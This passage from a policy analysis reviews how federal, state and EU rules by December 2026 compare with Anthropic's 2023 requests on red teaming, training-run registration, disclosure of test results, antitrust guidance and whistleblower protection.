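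Anthropic said that its wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it. Amodei also replied publicly to Nathan Calvin, a critic who had listed the draft among the company's failings. According to Mowshowitz's summary of the exchange, Amodei accepted that Anthropic could have handled the draft better and took responsibility, but defended the company's overall record. He pointed to decisions that had downsides for the company, such as supporting California's later transparency law when AI regulation was unpopular.

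That record is relevant to Anthropic's motives, but the objection to the court test remains. Testing before release is meant to allow earlier action, and evidence that a catastrophe is imminent may not exist until a model is already in use. The risk threshold that Anthropic proposed in 2023 was much lower. The company still asks for outside testing but has become more cautious about letting government act on the results.

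### The bills and the voluntary accord

By December 2026 members of Congress had produced three substantial bills on the most advanced AI models. The original FRONTIER Act, announced in July, had sponsors from both parties (Office of Representative Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026), but Obernolte, a Republican, has not formally joined Lori Trahan's revised version. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the revised version with two newer proposals: Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from three House members. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

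| Proposal | Who would test | Control over release | Stronger state laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | Models must meet federal safety standards; the commerce secretary can block release | Remain |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Developers need approval before release | Remain |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent verification organisations | Government can block dangerous models, but sets no binding safety standards | Remain |
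| Anthropic's draft | Independent evaluators, without a licence | Government must show a court an imminent catastrophic risk | Overrides some |

The SAFE AI Act goes furthest beyond what Anthropic asked for in 2023. Its evaluators would test models before a company used them internally as well as before public release. This matters because a developer can use a powerful model in its own research months before selling it. But most of the act's measures would take effect only after 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues consider its biggest problem. They say the MONITOR Act's approval rule would in effect formalize the Trump administration's current approach. If so, some developers may already feel they need the government's consent, although no statute requires it.

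None of the bills is likely to pass soon, and any that has not become law when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse. Compulsory red teaming has still not been adopted, though it has more support in Congress than at any time since Anthropic proposed it.

For now the main federal commitment on auditors is a voluntary accord that President Trump signed on 29 September 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The accord had no deadlines until the White House published some on 3 December. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that each company must hire an external auditor by 31 December, form an internal team to monitor model safety, and announce a timeline for technical safety controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies will also aim to have an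 independent board committee review their compliance by that date.

Faisal (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that a company faces no penalty for missing a deadline. Stan adds that the auditors have no set date for finishing their work. Anthropic already has METR working inside the company, so it probably has little to do to meet the December deadline. The accord will matter more for any signatory that has never given outsiders that kind of access.

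## Registration of training runs, disclosure of test results and antitrust guidance

For almost 15 months, the US government did roughly what Anthropic had asked on registration. A presidential order required developers to report their largest models to the Commerce Department, and it set the computing threshold for reporting at the level Anthropic had suggested. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, before the department had finished the rule that would have made reporting routine.

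### The reporting duty under Executive Order 14110

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. The order gave the commerce secretary 90 days to start requiring reports from companies developing, or intending to develop, a "dual-use foundation model" (Federal Register, 2023). These are large general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security, for example by helping non-experts make biological weapons. Until the secretary defined the term more exactly, the requirement covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA.

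Companies had to describe their current and planned training and how they protected it from attack. They also had to report who held the model's weights, how they secured them, and the results of red teaming. Until NIST issued guidance on red teaming, they had to report results on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, attempts to influence events, and a model's ability to copy itself.

The order also required anyone with a computing cluster capable of 10^20 operations per second to report its location and capacity. At its theoretical maximum, such a cluster would reach 10^26 operations in under 12 days, so the government would have known where most reportable training could happen. Anthropic had mentioned a chip registry only as something to explore.

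On 26 January 2024, two days before the deadline, the Commerce Department sent a compulsory survey to the companies it had identified. In September its Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, proposed a permanent reporting system in the Federal Register (2024). Each quarter, companies would email the bureau about any qualifying training planned for the next six months. The bureau would reply with questions, which the company would have 30 days to answer. The bureau expected the rule to affect between zero and 15 companies and to take them 5,000 hours a year in total, or about two months of one employee's time at each company if there were 15.

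| Subject | Anthropic's proposal | Order 14110 and the proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10^26 operations or higher | More than 10^26, with a lower threshold for biological models |
| Timing | Before training starts | Quarterly, covering plans for the next six months |
| Model size and type, total computing power, completion date | Listed | Not listed, but the bureau could ask |
| Safety plan and risk assessment | Listed | Red-team results and safety measures taken |
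| Monitoring and halting procedures | Listed | Not listed |
| Responsible staff | Listed | Not listed |
| Security of training and weights | Not listed | Required |
| Secrecy | Legal protection from disclosure and theft | No publication unless the president finds secrecy contrary to national defence |

The government asked developers for more information about security and test results than Anthropic had proposed, and less about how they would stop a training run that went wrong. The bureau could have asked about that too, because its list of topics included any other information about a model's safety. The quarterly timetable also left a gap, since a company that decided in late April to start training in May would not have had to report it until 15 July. But developers usually plan runs of this size many months ahead, so the six-month forecast would have covered most of them.

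The order's legal basis was less secure. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry for national defence. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University, called important parts of the order a significant overreach, because earlier presidents had used the act for shortages and production crises rather than to regulate a technology. The bureau had already argued in its proposal that the act lets the government collect information to study whether American industry can support defence, and that arms makers increasingly depended on AI. That seems a fair reading of the act for a survey, but it is more of a stretch to apply it to a permanent duty to report whether a model can copy itself.

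No court settled the question before Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, which he reported to Congress in the White House's *House Document 119-28* (2025). The proposed rule was still at the "Final Rule Stage" in the Commerce Department's spring 2025 agenda, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025), though that may just have been an old entry nobody had removed. The department's *Statement of Regulatory and Deregulatory Priorities* for FY2026 lists three main rules for the bureau, on AI exports, copper tariffs and drones. A 2026 summary of the department's agenda by a trade law firm, Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tariffs, Trade Remedies, Export Controls Among Rules on DOC Docket*, does not list the reporting rule as pending, completed or withdrawn, though it covers only trade rules. The bureau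 seems to have abandoned the rule without finishing it, and may never have formally withdrawn it. Registration had therefore been reversed by the end of 2025, and nothing has restored it since.

### Whether 10^26 was a sensible threshold

In September 2024 the bureau noted that all or virtually all models then in use fell below the threshold. A register that starts almost empty can still be useful, because it is meant to give notice of the next generation of models. A more serious problem is that a strong model may never reach the threshold.

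DeepSeek's V3, released in December 2024, is a good example. DeepSeek reports that the model uses 37 billion parameters at a time and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so V3 took roughly 3.3 × 10^24 operations, about a thirtieth of the threshold. CAISI later criticised the weak safeguards of the R1 model family, which was based on V3.

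A threshold based only on the computing power used in training leaves out the computing power used afterward. As Anthropic pointed out in July 2025, the newest reasoning models also become more capable when they have more computing power to work on a task.

Compute is easier to defend as a trigger for registration than as a way to decide which models are dangerous, because registering a harmless model only creates some paperwork. Anthropic had called the threshold a stopgap, and the order also treated it as temporary. It required the commerce secretary to update the threshold regularly, which would have limited the damage if the first one was badly chosen.

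The 10^26 threshold has outlasted the order, and both California and New York have put it into law. When Anthropic endorsed California's bill in September 2025, it called the threshold an acceptable starting point but warned that some powerful models might not be covered. California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the definitions, with its first recommendations due by 1 January 2027.

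### Substitutes for a register

Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 created a voluntary alternative. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), agencies would use classified tests of a model's cyber abilities to decide whether it counts as a "covered frontier model". Anthropic preferred capability testing in principle, and this approach is closer to that than a compute threshold is. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026) says that developers may ask the government about a model still under development and give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.

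That could give officials early warning, but only from developers who choose to take part. The Congressional Research Service warns of gaps if major companies decline. The order also focuses on cyberattacks, so a company could follow it fully and say little about biological weapons or loss of control.

The European Union has something much closer to compulsory pre-registration. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training uses more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. Because companies plan their computing in advance, this duty can arise before training ends, and the Commission's guidelines call for companies to estimate the total before a large run begins. DeepSeek's V3 would still have fallen below the threshold,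 although the Commission can also designate smaller models.

Anthropic wanted developers to register with their home country's government, whereas the European duty requires an American company selling in Europe to report to the European Commission. The Commission must also publish a list of systemic-risk models, subject to protection for trade secrets. The European system is still the closest thing to the register Anthropic wanted from the US government.

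### Disclosure of test results

Anthropic's request for disclosure, which allowed for confidentiality, has had more success, mostly outside the federal government. California and New York have chosen public summaries with some private reporting to officials, while the EU relies more on private reporting.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, as amended | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training threshold | More than 10^26 | More than 10^26 | More than 10^25 |
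| Main public documents | Safety framework and a report on each new model | Similar to California | Summary of training data |
| Main private reports | Risks from internal use; serious incidents | Serious incidents | Model documentation and serious incidents |
| Incident deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | Without undue delay |
| Status in December 2026 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Duties since August 2025; Commission enforcement since August 2026 |

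SB 53 places the most requirements on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. With each new frontier model, they must publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, including the results and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. They may redact trade secrets and security details but must keep the unredacted versions for five years. They must also regularly send California's emergency services office summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The law therefore allows some of the confidentiality Anthropic wanted but still requires public summaries.

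The law is also narrower than the 2023 request. It covers catastrophic risks, whereas Anthropic had asked for disclosure of evaluations in general, which would include tests for things like social bias. Developers can also summarize a reassuring result without giving enough detail for an outsider to check the method. When Anthropic endorsed the bill, it said developers should have to give more detail about their tests.

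Amendments agreed with Governor Kathy Hochul brought New York's law close to California's, but New York kept a much shorter deadline for reporting incidents and will create an oversight office in the state's financial regulator. Both states also met a smaller suggestion in Anthropic's 2023 comment, that industry and government design a system for reporting safety incidents.

The EU's approach is closest to Anthropic's original wording, because developers send most of the detailed evidence privately to the Commission's AI Office. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which Anthropic signed in 2025. Signatories commit to writing a safety framework and a report on each systemic-risk model, and to publishing summaries where these would help reduce risk.

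At the end of 2025, California's law had passed but its duties had not begun, New York's governor had just signed that state's law, and the Commission could not yet fine developers of general-purpose models. A year later, the rules had much more force. The request counts as changed because governments now require disclosure, but with a different scope from what Anthropic asked for and usually through summaries.

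Anthropic has moved in the same direction and now asks for more public disclosure than it did in 2023. *Policy*, its 2026 statement of priorities, says companies should have to publish catastrophic risk evaluations and summaries of their safety tests. It also backs SB 53, the RAISE Act, Illinois' SB 315 and the EU code.

### The federal challenge to state laws

Republicans in Congress tried in 2025 to block states from regulating AI for ten years, but the Senate removed the proposal by 99 to 1. Trump then sought to limit state AI laws through an order of 11 December 2025. The Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists his complaints, including that some states regulate beyond their borders and that a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination might force models to give false answers.

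The order created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also told the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard that would override conflicting state rules. That threatens laws like SB 53 more directly than the complaint about Colorado does. But the president cannot repeal a state law by order. He needs a court ruling, an agency with the necessary legal power, or an act of Congress. Congress had passed no such act by early December 2026.

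In July 2025 Anthropic said it would prefer a single national standard but opposed stopping states from acting if the federal government failed to. Its 2026 draft bill would replace the state laws it overrode with federal duties. This is consistent with the 2025 position in principle, but in practice that depends on whether the federal duties are as strong as the state ones, which the draft's critics doubted.

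### Whether Anthropic still wants registration

The transparency framework that Anthropic published in July 2025 for the largest developers did not repeat the company's request for registration, so developers would not have to tell the government about a training run before starting it. They would have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and release a summary of tests with each model, and they would face penalties for false statements about their compliance. Anthropic suggested limiting the rules to companies with, for example, about $100 million in annual revenue or $1 billion in yearly spending on research and equipment.

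Anthropic also did not ask for this when it endorsed SB 53 two months later, although it listed ways to improve the bill. Its 2026 policy page does not mention registration either. The page summarises Anthropic's newer framework for advanced AI as a set of duties to test models, use independent evaluators, and disclose risk assessments and safety incidents.

This is a change of emphasis. Registration gives a government time to prepare for a model, whereas published test results describe one that is finished or nearly finished. The change may be tactical, since a new register had little chance under the president who had just abolished the old one. Anthropic may also think that ongoing disclosure serves much the same purpose. Its later proposals leave registration out, but these documents do not show that Anthropic has rejected the idea, so the ask is better described as reversed by government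 than as dropped by the company.

### Antitrust guidance

Antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrict trade. Sharing news of a dangerous software flaw is unlikely to cause legal trouble. An agreement to delay new models until they pass a safety test is riskier, because it could look like a pact to limit supply. Anthropic wanted regulators to clarify which kinds of cooperation are legal.

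Antitrust guidance of this kind had a precedent in a 2014 joint statement by the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which said that properly designed sharing of information about cyber threats was unlikely to break antitrust law. The agencies do not appear to have issued an equivalent for AI safety.

There is less general antitrust guidance now than when Anthropic asked for it. In December 2024 the two agencies withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors, issued in 2000, and did not replace them. They sought public comments on possible new guidance in early 2026, but this does not yet answer Anthropic's question. The request was unmet at the end of 2025 and appears to remain so.

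The lack of antitrust guidance has not prevented companies from cooperating on research and information sharing. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, in July 2023, a month after Anthropic's comment. A company can also ask the Justice Department to state in a letter whether it would challenge a specific plan. The lack of guidance probably matters more for any agreement to slow down. Anthropic's 2026 policy page does not mention antitrust, but that is too little evidence to say that the company has lost interest.

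### Whistleblower protection

California has largely met Anthropic's suggestion on whistleblowers. If an employee who works on serious safety risks reports a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law, SB 53 bars the developer from punishing them for it. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates on the investigation to anyone who uses it.

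SB 53 goes further than Anthropic's 2023 proposal by letting employees go straight to the state attorney general or federal authorities. Anthropic had pictured them exhausting internal procedures first. Direct access matters when the people accused of hiding a danger also control the internal investigation. But the law's special protection covers only staff responsible for assessing or managing critical risks, so an engineer on another team who finds a problem may have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

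Anthropic returned to whistleblower protection in its July 2025 framework, which proposed making it illegal for a developer to lie about following its own safety plan. An employee who exposed such a lie would then be reporting a violation of the law and could use existing whistleblower protections. New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower section of its own. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a bill in May 2025 to protect AI employees nationwide, but Congress does not appear to have passed it. California had adopted protections by the end of 2025, and they took effect on January 1, 2026.
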